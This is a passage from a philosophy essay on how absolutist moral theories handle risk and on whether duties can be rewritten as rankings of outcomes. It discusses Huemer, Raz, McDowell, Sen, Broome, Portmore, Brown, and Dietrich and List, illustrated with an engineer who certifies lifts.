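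In Smith and Jackson's example, two skiers on different paths are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. Your moral theory tells you to kill a skier who is doing this deliberately, but absolutely forbids killing one who has no idea of the danger. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent, and each skier, independently, has a 6 per cent chance of being innocent. You may shoot the first, and you may shoot the second. The chance that at least one of them is innocent is

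1 − 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.1164

or nearly 12 per cent, so you may not shoot both. An absolutist could reply that we should judge each shot separately. But then a marksman who could hit both skiers with a single bullet would have to use two.

The same arithmetic would prevent Ana from doing her job. If each certificate has a 0.8 per cent chance of being false and the threshold is 1 per cent, she may sign any one of them. But if she signs 300 in a year, the chance that at least one is false is about 91 per cent, which is far above the threshold.

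Huemer thinks this violates a plausible principle: if it is all right to do A whether or not you do B, and all right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is all right to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases like that of a bomb-disposal officer who can make a bomb safe by cutting either of two wires but would set it off by cutting both. Cutting either wire is all right only if she leaves the other uncut. Ana's certificates are different, because signing one has no effect on the lift in the next building.

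An absolutist could deny that they are separate, and say that each risk Ana takes uses up some of what she is allowed. Huemer applies this idea to juries. Suppose jurors may run a total risk of 5 per cent of convicting an innocent person. A new jury could convict someone who is 95 per cent likely to be guilty, but a jury that had already convicted another defendant with a 4 per cent chance of innocence would have to be 99 per cent sure. It is hard to see why the proof needed to convict one defendant should depend on whether the jurors had already convicted another.

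Another suggestion, from Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch, is to limit the risk to each potential victim. Many small risks to different people would then be acceptable, as long as no one person faced too large a risk. Huemer answers with the case of a soldier who can end a just war in either of two ways, each of which would save far more lives than it would take. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. If the limit is 10 per cent, shooting the brother is forbidden but destroying a city is not, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10 per cent.

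### Can an absolutist live with risk?

Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* offers the most systematic defence of absolutism. He asks for a theory that gives a verdict on every act, permits some risks of wrongdoing, forbids others, and treats morally equivalent acts alike. He proves that no theory can do all four if it forbids acts solely for their own features, regardless of the alternatives, as the usual threshold theories do. But he argues that other kinds of absolutism can meet the conditions with an unorthodox decision rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he has combined lexical utilities with a policy of ignoring very small probabilities.

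Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this policy "discounting" and agrees that it would let absolutists give enough guidance about risk. It would let Ana stop inspecting. But she would still need to know whether to apply the cut-off to each certificate or to a year's work, because three hundred risks that each fall below the cut-off can together exceed it.

Absolutists can also keep orthodox expected utility theory, as Lazar and Lee-Stronach argue in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019). They can use the method that gave Ana a utility function without a price, making the value of ordinary goods level off below the disvalue of the wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, the total value of saving lives can never exceed 100, however many are saved, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. No number of lives saved then justifies killing someone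 for certain, but saving enough lives can justify up to a 10 per cent risk of doing so.

This seems much closer to what Ana believes than the two-entry utilities were. But the ceiling has odd effects when someone plans ahead. Suppose a false certificate counts as −1,000, two are twice as bad as one, and each certificate Ana signs has a one in a thousand chance of being false. The risk of error then reduces expected utility by 1 for each certificate she signs, while the good that all her certificates do can't be worth more than 100. She should therefore not plan a career in which she signs more than a hundred, even if a whole city depends on its lifts. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that anyone with utilities bounded in this way becomes extremely averse to risk when things are already going nearly as well as they can.

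Huemer gives up absolutism and lets every reason have a finite weight. If committing a wrong for certain has weight W, committing it with probability p has weight p × W. The risks then add up sensibly, because the benefits of Ana's certificates can add up too. Huemer stresses that W can be so large that only extreme circumstances outweigh it. This is probably the best of the proposals as advice about risk, but it also means that even a wrong committed for certain can be outweighed, although perhaps not by anything a client could ever offer.

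Ana could object that these proposals misdescribe her principle. She refuses to certify what she doesn't believe; she has never tried to minimise the number of false certificates in the world, or even the number with her name on them. If one of a hundred honest certificates turns out to be false, she has made a mistake but hasn't told a lie, so honest certificates don't add up to a dishonest one in the way that risks add up. Huemer discusses a similar defence based on what a person intends. He doubts that people can be completely certain of their own intentions, and he asks how likely it must be that a victim is innocent before harming him on purpose is absolutely wrong. We can similarly ask Ana how sure she must be before her signature is honest. She does need a standard of evidence, but inspectors already have one, and applying it 300 times doesn't make the last certificate less honest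 than the first.

Expected utility theory has trouble with a principle like this for another reason. If Ana signs without looking and the lift happens to be sound, the residents come to no harm, but many people would say she has still wronged them. If they are right, the moral quality of what happened depends on how likely a worse result was. But orthodox expected utility theory gives each outcome a value that does not depend on its probability or on what else might have happened.

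### Reasons that are never weighed

Even when morality has lexical priority, the client's money still counts, because it is the second entry in the ranking and can break a tie. If a gunman forces Ana to sign one of two equally false certificates, and one of them comes with 5,000 euros, the two-entry ranking implies that she should sign that one. But she might think that money for a false certificate is no reason to choose it.

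The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers one way to understand a difference in kind between reasons. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he describes a woman who, after an exhausting day, has to decide by midnight whether to make a complicated investment. She turns it down without working out whether it is a good one, because she is too tired to trust her judgement. Raz calls her tiredness an *exclusionary reason*, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. It is not a drawback of the investment to be weighed against the expected profit.

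Raz thinks that promises, orders and rules also give people exclusionary reasons. A professional code might require Ana to ignore her own profit when she decides what to certify. The 5,000 euros would still repair her roof, but she has a reason not to act on that fact, and the reason applies equally to five million. If the client had kidnapped a child and would release her only in return for the certificate, Ana could still take the child's life into account, because the code excludes her profit but doesn't cover ransoms. Exclusionary reasons therefore rule out considerations by kind, and not simply by size.

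But the tired investor has no moral reason for turning down the offer. Exclusionary reasons help explain why Ana doesn't bargain with her client, but they don't distinguish morality from other kinds of discipline.

John McDowell made a stronger claim than Raz, for whom an excluded reason is still a reason. *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978) draws on Aristotle's distinction between a virtuous person and one who merely controls herself. A self-controlled engineer sees the money as a reason to sign, but resists it. According to McDowell, a virtuous engineer who sees what the situation requires of her doesn't weigh the money at all. The requirement *silences* it, so it is no reason to sign, although it would be an excellent reason to take on an honest job.

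Silencing is a convincing account of how a decent person treats a bribe, but it is less convincing when doing right requires a great sacrifice. Suppose the client will kill Ana unless she signs. She may be right to refuse, but it would be strange to tell her that staying alive was no reason to sign. McDowell accepts that a virtuous person may value her life highly in general, but thinks she will give it up without a struggle when virtue requires it. Many people will find this too serene. We admire someone who dies for others partly because she had such a good reason not to. Raz can explain this better, because on his view the reason survives.

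Three engineers who would refuse every sum rank signing and refusing identically, even if the first puts money lexically below honesty, the second thinks that her code excludes it, and for the third it is silenced. The gunman's offer could separate the first from the others, because she would sign the certificate that comes with the envelope, while they need not care which one they sign. A theorist can represent this difference too, by describing the options finely enough and giving money no weight when it comes with a false certificate and its usual weight when it doesn't.

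A weight of zero, however, would also fit an engineer who ignores the envelope because she assumes the notes are forged. The number shows that the money makes no difference to her, but not why. It also can't distinguish the second engineer from the third, since the two may make the same choices in every situation we can devise. If we asked them whether the leaking roof had been a reason to sign, the second would say that it had, but not one she was entitled to act on, while the third would say that it hadn't.

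## Rewriting duties as rankings of outcomes

The three engineers who refuse every bribe share a ranking because they follow the same simple rule, never to sign a certificate they know to be false. Other moral rules depend on who is acting, when she acts or what else she could have done, so it is less obvious that a ranking can reproduce what those rules permit and forbid.

### The last apple

Good manners are a mild example. Erna, the dinner guest who won't take the last piece of fruit, closely resembles a guest in Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), who takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket but takes an apple when there are two.

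Let x be taking nothing, y taking one apple and z taking the other. The guest chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}. This violates a consistency condition that Sen called α, which requires someone who chooses an option from a set to choose it from any subset that contains it. No utility function fits the guest's choices, because the first requires u(x) > u(y) and the second requires u(y) > u(x).

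She isn't confused, though, and the finer description that made sense of Erna's choices works for hers too:

an apple that leaves another ≻ nothing ≻ the last apple

The numbers 3, 2 and 1 now represent her choices perfectly well.

In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest learns something about her host from the offer of cocaine, so tea no longer looks like the same prospect. In the apple example, the guest learns nothing new about the other apple when a second is added, and the only change is whether taking it would be rude. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

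Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, would leave the description of the apple unchanged and state the norm separately. Their model includes a list of forbidden pairs, each made up of a menu and an item that nobody may choose from it. One pair rules out the last apple when the only alternative is nothing. The guest then chooses whatever she ranks highest among the remaining items. This seems closer to how manners work, since she may like the last apple as much as any other. But Bossert and Suzumura place almost no limits on the list, and if it can forbid everything except what a person actually chose, any behaviour counts as rational. They say that they don't recommend arbitrary norms, but their model provides no way to tell which norms are arbitrary.

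### Which differences may count

Redescription has the same problem, which led John Broome to propose treating two outcomes as different only where it is rational to prefer one to the other. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out the underlying argument, which concerns a man called Maurice.

Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and would rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But when the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering. He explains that staying at home would then make him look like a coward, whereas nobody thinks it cowardly to turn down Rome. If we distinguish "home, having turned down Rome" from "home, having turned down the mountains", his ranking is consistent:

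home (not Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountains ≻ home (not mountains)

Broome says, without calling Maurice irrational, that transitivity forbids nothing if every such distinction is allowed. To avoid this, we can either count the two ways of staying at home as the same outcome, or count them as different but require Maurice to be indifferent between them unless he has good reason to prefer one.

Either remedy is awkward for followers of David Hume. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) describes a moderate Humean as someone who thinks that no single preference is irrational, but that some combinations are. Broome argues that this position is unstable because, to give transitivity any force, the moderate has to say that certain differences are not worth caring about, which means criticising single preferences.

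James Dreier tried to defend the moderate by asking Maurice whether he actually cares about what he turned down. Maurice's preferences would be irrational if he had failed to notice the cycle, or had noticed and not cared, but they are fine if he minds looking like a coward. Dreier's test has Maurice compare staying at home after turning down Rome with going mountaineering, and Mamou objects that this is the wrong comparison for some people. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but she does so because a trip to Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home, so for her the outcome that needs splitting is Rome.

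Dreier could presumably adjust the test to find the right comparison. A guest who declines the last apple only when the basket is made of wicker shows a more important difference between him and Broome. She passes Dreier's test if she sincerely cares about wicker, but she fails Broome's unless wicker is worth caring about. Dreier's test is probably good enough for predicting what she will eat. But turning a moral rule into a ranking requires knowing which features of a situation matter morally, and asking people what they care about won't settle that.

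### A ban on killing to prevent killings

Philosophers also use redescription to turn whole moral theories into rankings of outcomes. *Consequentialism*, in its simplest form, is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. It seems to conflict with duties that hold even when breaking them would do more good. To *consequentialize* a theory that contains such duties is to find a ranking of outcomes that makes the same acts right under consequentialism as under the theory. Portmore's *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) does this, as Dreier did in 1993, by counting whatever features of acts are relevant under the theory as features of outcomes.

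Suppose two kidnappers will each kill a hostage unless Ana kills a third hostage. Many people think she must not do it. To reproduce this verdict in a ranking of outcomes, we first count Ana's act as part of its outcome. The "outcome" of a choice here means everything that would be true if she made it, so one outcome includes a killing by Ana and the other includes two killings by the kidnappers.

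We then have to rank the outcomes. It isn't enough to say that killings are very bad, because more killings happen if Ana refuses, and two are worse than one however much weight we give to each. The philosopher Robert Nozick called this kind of ranking a "utilitarianism of rights" and pointed out that it would require people to violate rights whenever doing so reduced the total number of violations.

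The usual solution is to make the ranking *agent-relative*, so that it gives special weight to what the agent herself does. In the last column of this table, a killing by Ana has ten times the weight of a killing by anyone else.

| | Killings by Ana | Killings by others | All count equally | Ana's count tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana kills | 1 | 0 | −1 | −10 |
| Ana refuses | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

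Refusing now ranks highest. A weight of ten would require Ana to kill if there were eleven kidnappers. This suits people who think an emergency can override the ban. An absolutist can instead give Ana's own killings lexical priority.

Each kidnapper's ranking likewise gives extra weight to his own killings. A bystander has no special reason to mind who does the killing, so her ranking puts the outcome with one death first. She and Ana rank the same two outcomes in opposite orders, and on this view neither is mistaken. The usual justification, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, is that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. If Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own, he should care more about his own promise, because he isn't responsible for theirs in the same way.

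Philosophers call a ban of this kind an *agent-centred restriction*. On the usual account, the ban is a constraint on pursuing good outcomes, not part of what makes them good. Portmore argues in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions* that a ranking of outcomes accommodates the ban more plausibly than this account does.

### When the later killings are her own

Suppose that a blackmailer is going to order Ana to kill two people tomorrow, and she knows that she will give in. She can prevent those killings only by killing his messenger today. The messenger is innocent and doesn't know what he is carrying. People who think that Ana must not kill one hostage to stop the kidnappers will usually say that she must not kill the messenger either, and that she should refuse the blackmailer tomorrow.

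The agent-relative ranking gives the wrong answer here. All three killings would be Ana's, so killing the messenger scores −10 and sparing him scores −20. To reproduce the verdict, we have to make the ranking relative to time as well, giving extra weight only to killings that Ana commits at the time of her choice.

| | Today's ranking | Tomorrow's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Kills the messenger today, nobody tomorrow | −10 | −1 |
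| Kills nobody today, two people tomorrow | −2 | −20 |

The verdict is right on both days. By today's ranking, Ana should spare the messenger. Tomorrow, having spared him, she can kill two people, which scores −20, or refuse, which scores 0, so she should refuse.

But the two columns rank the same pair of histories in opposite orders. If Ana gives in tomorrow, tomorrow's ranking implies that it would have been better if she had killed the messenger today. Many people who accept the ban would deny that she should wish she had. A defender can answer that the ranking has to be right only about options that are still open, and nobody can choose what happened yesterday. This saves the verdicts, but it means we should ignore much of the ranking.

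The appeal to special responsibility doesn't help either. It explains why Ana should care more about her own killings than about a kidnapper's, but she is just as responsible for what she does tomorrow as for what she does today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether consequentialists can plausibly explain why someone may not break such a ban even to reduce how often she breaks it herself.

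### The claim that every plausible theory has a counterpart

Portmore claims that any plausible moral theory can be consequentialized. This claim is known as the *deontic equivalence thesis* because deontic verdicts are those about what is required, permitted or forbidden. In Dreier's version, quoted in S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017), each plausible view has a consequentialist equivalent that gives the same verdict on every act. This leaves open whether giving the same verdicts is enough to make them the same theory.

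One reason to believe the thesis is that there is a general method for building the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this method the *Footian procedure*, after Philippa Foot. In each situation, we rank the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcome of every act it forbids, which requires only a list of the theory's verdicts.

The method can fail only if the same outcomes occur in different situations and the verdicts there require us to rank them differently. This happened with the apples, and we can always prevent it in the same way, by including in each outcome who acted, when, and what else she could have done. No outcome can then occur in two different choices, so the ranking we need for one choice can't conflict with the ranking we need for another.

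But this rewriting would work equally well for a theory that forbade lying only to people whose surnames begin with a vowel. Some ranking will fit any theory that permits at least one act in every situation, so we learn nothing about a theory from the fact that a ranking fits it. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* presents this as a dilemma about Aristotelian and Kantian ethics. Either the consequentialist leaves out features that these theories treat as relevant and gets some verdicts wrong, or she includes them and no longer has a substantive form of consequentialism.

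### Brown's three conditions

To find out whether consequentialism rules anything out, we need a definition of it that doesn't let outcomes vary without limit. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, offers a generous one. He doesn't require good outcomes to explain why acts are right, and he lets "the good" mean whatever it is that people ought to maximise. But he does require there to be exactly one complete and transitive ranking of possible worlds, such that the right acts in any situation are those that bring about the highest-ranked worlds available. He proves that a theory meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

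- *Agent neutrality*: if it is right for one person to choose a world from a given set, it is right for anyone.
- *No moral dilemmas*: every choice includes at least one right option.
- *Dominance*: if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

The harder half of the proof builds a ranking of worlds from verdicts about which options are right. Brown ranks one world at least as high as another if it would be right to choose it when the two were the only options. Because there are no dilemmas, at least one of the two must be right, so the ranking is complete. Dominance prevents the verdicts about pairs from forming a cycle and ensures that they also settle larger choices. Agent neutrality makes the ranking the same for everyone.

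A ban on killing that applies even when killing would prevent other killings fails the first condition. Given a choice between a world in which only Ana kills someone and one in which only a kidnapper does, Ana ought to choose the second, but the kidnapper ought to choose the first.

Brown considers the obvious reply that the ranking should be agent-relative. Two runners in a race both aim to win, although only one can. Similarly, perhaps everyone ought to maximise one thing, respecting rights, and each person does so by respecting them herself. To express this, we can rank pairs of a world and a person instead of ranking worlds. But Ana's duties determine only the order of the pairs that contain Ana, and Marc's duties only the order of the pairs that contain Marc. Nothing determines whether a pair containing Ana ranks above a pair containing Marc. Many rankings therefore fit the same duties,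 and Brown concludes that none of them is *the* good.

This is a serious objection for anyone who wants morality to consist in promoting a single thing. It matters much less if we only want to know whether rankings can reproduce the verdicts. We can give Ana one ranking and Marc another without comparing them. Utility functions contain arbitrary numbers too, and they still represent a person's ranking.

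Brown's result also depends on including choices that nobody could face, such as choices between worlds in which the person choosing doesn't exist. He admits that if we kept to realistic choices, Ana and the kidnapper might never have the same worlds to choose from, and then agent neutrality would exclude nothing. So his limits, like Sen's condition α, exclude anything only if we restrict how finely we distinguish outcomes.

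### Good enough

The guest who leaves the last apple violates dominance. If taking nothing is right and taking the apple is wrong in one choice, dominance requires that taking the apple be wrong in every choice where she could take nothing. But taking it is acceptable when there is a second apple.

Brown shows that some theories about much more important matters do the same. On one of them, which he made up as an illustration, an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as every alternative. Suppose Ana can produce 80, 100 or 120 units. She needs at least 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If we replace the 120 with 60, she needs only 80, so 80 and 100 are both right. We must therefore rank 100 above 80 for the first choice but rank them equally for the second. This makes theories that let people do less than the best difficult to express in one ranking, even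 when they concern only the amount of well-being.

### Permission to do less than the best

Most people think giving a kidney to a stranger is morally better than keeping it, but that keeping it is not wrong. Philosophers call acts like giving the kidney *supererogatory*, meaning good but beyond duty. If we rank giving above keeping, the consequentialist rule that we must choose a highest-ranked outcome forbids keeping the kidney.

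Ranking giving the kidney equally with keeping it has an implausible consequence. Suppose Ana could also give her kidney and have a slightly shorter stay in hospital, which is better than giving it with the longer stay. If giving it with the longer stay ranks equally with keeping it, giving it with the shorter stay must rank above keeping it. Ana would then have a duty to donate just because her stay would be slightly shorter.

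Portmore (2003), in *Position-relative consequentialism, agent-centered options, and supererogation*, ranks outcomes in two ways, morally and all things considered. From Ana's position, keeping her kidney may be better all things considered, although donating it is morally better. In that case, she is permitted to do either. Neither ranking is her preference in the broad sense, which is her total comparative evaluation. If she decides to donate, that evaluation puts donating first, wherever the other two rankings place it.

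The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some simpler theories of this type, in which an act is permissible unless some alternative is better on both rankings. In Theodore Sider's *self/other utilitarianism*, the first ranking counts everyone's well-being and the second counts everyone's except the agent's. Suppose Ana has a severe headache, a stranger has a mild one, and there is only one aspirin. Taking it herself is better overall, but giving it to the stranger is better for others, so she may do either.

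This theory lets Ana make sacrifices, but it doesn't let her refuse to make them when others would gain more. Suppose she needs two tablets of a strong painkiller because she has built up a tolerance to it, while each of two strangers in equal pain needs only one. Giving the tablets away is better on both rankings, so she has to do it. *Schefflerian utilitarianism*, which Portmore has discussed, avoids this by counting the agent's own well-being ten times in the first ranking. If relief for one person is worth 1, the figures are:

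| | Everyone's relief, Ana's counted tenfold | Others' relief |
|---|---|---|
| Ana takes both tablets | 10 | 0 |
| Each stranger takes one | 2 | 2 |
| Ana throws the tablets away | 0 | 0 |

The first two options are permissible because each is best on one ranking. The third is wrong because giving the tablets to the strangers is better on both. If the tablets could relieve eleven strangers, Ana would have to give them away.

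The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the number ten arbitrary, and the second ranking looks like a device for getting the right verdicts. The complaint about the number isn't very damaging, since anyone who thinks morality can require some sacrifices but not others must draw a line somewhere. The complaint about the second ranking is more serious, and Portmore has since developed more sophisticated versions to answer it.

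Brown shows that two rankings do not always reduce to one, using an example that we can adapt to aspirin. Suppose Ana and a stranger have equally bad headaches and Ana has two aspirins. Self/other utilitarianism lets her take one and give the other away. It also lets her give one away and go without, since that is just as good for others. But she may not take one and throw the other in the bin. If she has only one aspirin, she may either give it away or keep it. The outcome "Ana's headache goes and the stranger's doesn't" is therefore wrong in the first case and right in the second, which violates dominance because "the stranger's goes and Ana's doesn't" is available and right in both.

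We can repair the single ranking by counting keeping the only aspirin and keeping one while throwing the other away as different outcomes. Broome would surely allow this, because it is reasonable to care whether help was wasted. So permissions, like manners, can fit into one ranking if we describe outcomes with enough detail about the menu. But we knew which details to include only because we had already decided when Ana may keep an aspirin.

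### When every option is wrong

Suppose Ana has carelessly promised her car to both Marc and Lena for the same evening, and neither will release her from the promise. If breaking a promise is always wrong, she will do wrong whether she gives the keys to Marc, to Lena or to nobody. A theory that allows this violates Brown's second condition. The consequentialist rule cannot produce this result, because it permits any top-ranked option, and a complete and transitive ranking of a few options always has at least one.

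Martin Peterson suggested a circular ranking. If A outranks B, B outranks C and C outranks A, each option has a better alternative, so every option is wrong. Such a ranking isn't transitive, so no utility function can represent it. It also fits Ana's case badly. With only three options, the circle has to include all of them, so giving the keys to nobody would have to outrank giving them to Marc or to Lena, even though it would break both promises and help no one. If a dilemma has only two options, each would have to outrank the other.

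The ranking could also be left incomplete. Perhaps breaking the promise to Marc is neither better than, worse than, nor as bad as breaking the promise to Lena. If an act is right only when it is at least as good as every alternative, then neither act is right. Brown objects to this standard. Suppose he promises to show a friend one of the most impressive sights in Britain, and takes her to Salisbury Cathedral. If she later learns that the cathedral and Stonehenge can't be compared, she has no complaint, because he didn't pass over anything more impressive. He thinks a consequentialist must likewise accept that an option is permissible if nothing available is better.

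Dreier responds that no plausible theory contains dilemmas, so they can't be counterexamples to a thesis about plausible theories. Brown also finds dilemmas implausible, and is glad that consequentialism excludes them because this shows that consequentialism isn't empty. Neither response will persuade people who believe in dilemmas, since the dispute is about whether Ana's situation is possible, which a definition of consequentialism can't settle.

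Ana still has to decide what to do with the keys. She may rank giving them to Lena first, because Lena has a concert and Marc only wants to visit a friend. This ranking is complete and transitive, and an economist could use it to predict what she will do. She can hold it and still believe that she will wrong Marc, unless we also assume that whatever she ranks first must be permissible.

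## What a ranking with the right verdicts still leaves out

Suppose that every plausible moral theory has a ranking that matches its verdicts on every act, even if, given Brown's limits, we may have to describe outcomes very finely to get one. Anyone who follows a theory's ranking will then do exactly what the theory requires. But people also expect a moral theory to explain why an act is wrong, whom it wrongs and how to respond to it.

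### Two theories of the false certificate

Suppose that somebody relies on every certificate Ana signs. Two theories could explain why she must not sign a false one. On the *trust theory*, signing is wrong because it misleads the people who rely on her. On the *integrity theory*, it is wrong because she puts her name to something she doesn't believe. Signing any certificate she believes to be false does both, so the theories forbid the same signatures, and the same ranking fits both.

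Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, propose a way of representing moral theories that keeps these two apart. Their representation has two parts. One specifies which properties matter in each context. The other is a *weighing relation*, which specifies which sets of properties outweigh which others. Let N(x, K) be the set of relevant properties that option x has in context K. Then x is permissible in K if and only if

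N(x, K) weighs at least as much as N(y, K), for every option y available in K.

| | Trust theory | Integrity theory |
|---|---|---|
| What matters | Whether the choice misleads someone who relies on Ana | Whether Ana signs what she doesn't believe |
| How it matters | Not misleading anyone outweighs misleading someone | Not signing what she doesn't believe outweighs signing it |
| She believes the lift is unsafe | She must refuse | She must refuse |
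| She believes the lift is sound | She may sign or refuse | She may sign or refuse |

An ordinary ranking of Ana's options records only the last two rows.

Some properties belong to an option in any context, such as a dish being vegetarian, while others also depend on the context, such as being the most calorific dish on the menu. Dietrich and List allow both kinds, so they can represent theories that no ranking fits unless we redescribe the options. In an example inspired by the philosopher Larry Temkin, we can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. Total welfare is 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 respectively. Some people would help the 10,000 rather than the one, and the billions rather than the 10,000, but would cure the one rather than help the billions.

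These choices go in a circle, as Maurice's did. To make sense of them, Dietrich and List add the property of being disrespectful. An option is disrespectful if choosing it makes somebody lose very much more than anyone would lose under some alternative. Helping the billions is disrespectful when we could save a life instead, but not when the only alternative is to help the 10,000. If any option without this property outweighs any option with it, and more welfare otherwise outweighs less, then a transitive weighing relation produces all three choices. The property also explains why the last choice differs from the others.

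### Whether the grounds matter if the verdicts agree

Dietrich and List conclude that verdicts *underdetermine* moral theory, meaning that a complete list of what a theory permits and forbids does not settle which theory it is. They compare this to a problem the philosopher W. V. Quine raised about science, that two theories can predict the same observations but explain them differently. Instrumentalists think the choice between such theories matters little, because the point of a theory is to fit the observations. Realists think at most one of the explanations is true. Dreier takes something like the instrumentalist's attitude to moral theories, but Dietrich and List think anyone who considers moral reasons important should side with the realist.

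Some of the differences their method reveals do look like differences of notation. They represent egoism, the view that people should pursue their own welfare, in two ways. On the first, Ana's welfare matters when Ana is choosing, and Marc's matters when Marc is choosing. On the second, the same thing matters whoever is choosing: the chooser's own welfare. The two agree in every possible situation, and it is hard to see what two egoists would be arguing about if they disagreed over which was correct.

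The trust and integrity theories differ in more than notation. If the client wants a false certificate for a file that nobody will ever open, Ana has no reason to refuse under the trust theory, but she does under the integrity theory. Dreier could reply that this is a difference in verdicts, so we still need not look beyond verdicts. But we worked out these new verdicts from the theories' reasons, and could not have worked them out from a ranking that covered only certificates with readers.

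In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Schwarz doubts that their model tells us what a reason is. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model on which only the colour of the cup matters would predict her preference just as well. We can exclude the colour by requiring that the relevant properties be her reasons, but then we need to know her reasons before we can build the model. Schwarz adds that the model leaves out many of the reasons people give. It makes sense to carry an umbrella because it is raining, but we care about staying dry, not about the rain. Similarly, Ana would give the worn brakes as a reason, although on the trust theory they matter only because they would make her certificate misleading.

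These are good objections to the model as an analysis of reasons. They are weaker objections to it as a way of recording moral theories, since a theory's defenders can tell us what they think matters. Dietrich and List warn that unless we limit which properties may count, their model will fit any set of verdicts, as a ranking does when we may redescribe outcomes freely.

### Three arguments for rewriting a theory

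S. Andrew Schroeder argues in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that people who want to consequentialize moral theories have offered three separate arguments, none of which should worry a committed opponent of consequentialism.

Portmore argues that there is something compelling about the idea that we may always bring about the best outcome. By rewriting a common-sense theory, we can keep this idea without accepting the verdicts that make simple consequentialism hard to believe. Schroeder replies that we may lose something just as compelling. A *contractualist*, who thinks that the rightness of an act rests on agreement between people, may find what is lost more attractive than the idea about outcomes. Portmore can disagree with the contractualist, but he can say little to change her mind.

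Dreier argues that a theory and its rewritten version are the same theory, because calling an outcome "good" only means that it is worth choosing. But many people think that an outcome's goodness is just one of the things that make it worth choosing. Schroeder uses the example of a view Nozick described, on which we should maximise the happiness of all living beings but must never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in amounts that we can trade off, while the ban only divides acts into permitted and forbidden ones. Someone who holds this view therefore has a good reason to count happiness, but not obedience to the ban, as part of the good. Schroeder also points out that Portmore and Dreier can't both be right, because Portmore thinks the rewritten version is more attractive than the original, and Dreier thinks they are the same theory.

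The remaining argument is a practical one, that putting all theories in the same form lets us compare them easily and apply the tools of decision theory to them. Someone can accept this and still think consequentialism is false. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele, who have built models of this kind, admit that the models misrepresent people's justifications or make them hard to see. Schroeder worries that a model's form also affects which questions seem natural. Colyvan and his colleagues ask how a deontologist should rank an act that is equally likely to fulfil an obligation or to be morally neutral. A follower of Kant may think that no act is like this, because she judges the principle a person acts on, which doesn't depend on how things turn out. She still has to advise Ana about risk, but her advice may not involve assigning values to outcomes.

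Schroeder's example from economics is cost-effectiveness analysis. Suppose two health programmes cost the same. One would add 100 years of healthy life among people who already expect to live to eighty, and the other would add 95 years among people who would otherwise die young. The simplest analysis favours the first, but an economist could use the same method and account for fairness by giving more weight to people who are worse off.

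In practice, though, economists rarely change the simple version. In writing about how to construct the disability-adjusted life year, a common measure of population health, Christopher Murray proposed adjusting it for ethical values only where there was something like a consensus. He decided not to adjust it for distribution because the evidence about people's views was mixed. So the measure ignores distribution by default, although Murray cites evidence that most people think distribution matters. Schroeder adds that officials often rely on such analyses without realising what they omit. He thinks economists should keep the method but make a special effort to include distribution.

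### Doing the right thing for the wrong reason

Paul Hurley denies that the verdicts match. In *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?*, he borrows Derek Parfit's example of a vicious gangster who pays for his coffee out of self-interest. Ana's colleague, who refuses the bribe for fear of prosecution, is a milder case. She does the right thing, but on Hurley's reading of Aristotle and Kant, she does not *act rightly*, because she refuses for the wrong reason.

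If we describe each outcome only as someone refusing, Ana's refusal and her colleague's rank equally, and the ranking leaves out this further verdict. We could include it by ranking "refuses because people could die" above "refuses for fear of prison". But the first ranks higher only because Ana is acting rightly, according to Aristotle or Kant. Hurley concludes that we have then reproduced their theory and merely called right action an outcome. In a trivial sense, every act has an outcome that includes the act itself, since anyone who keeps a promise brings it about that she has kept it. A consequentialist has to make the stronger claim that her reason to keep the promise comes from the value of this outcome.

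Some philosophers would reply that Ana and her colleague both did their duty and differ only in character. Hurley answers with a comparison to belief. We can judge a belief by whether it is true, and also by whether it amounts to knowledge, which depends on the believer's reasons. The comparison shows that a judgement about an act may depend on why someone did it. It is less convincing as evidence that the colleague failed in a *duty*, and if she didn't, a ranking of refusals gets her duties right. Hurley's other point, that the more detailed ranking merely repeats the original theory, is harder for a consequentialist to answer, but it won't bother a modeller, who only wanted to put the theory in a different form.

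### Why outcomes seemed to be all that mattered

Muñoz (2020) argues in *The Rejection of Consequentializing* that rewriting a theory undermines the main reason for wanting it to be consequentialist. A ranking that forbids Ana to kill one hostage to save two has to treat the killing itself as bad, because killing one would have better effects than refusing.

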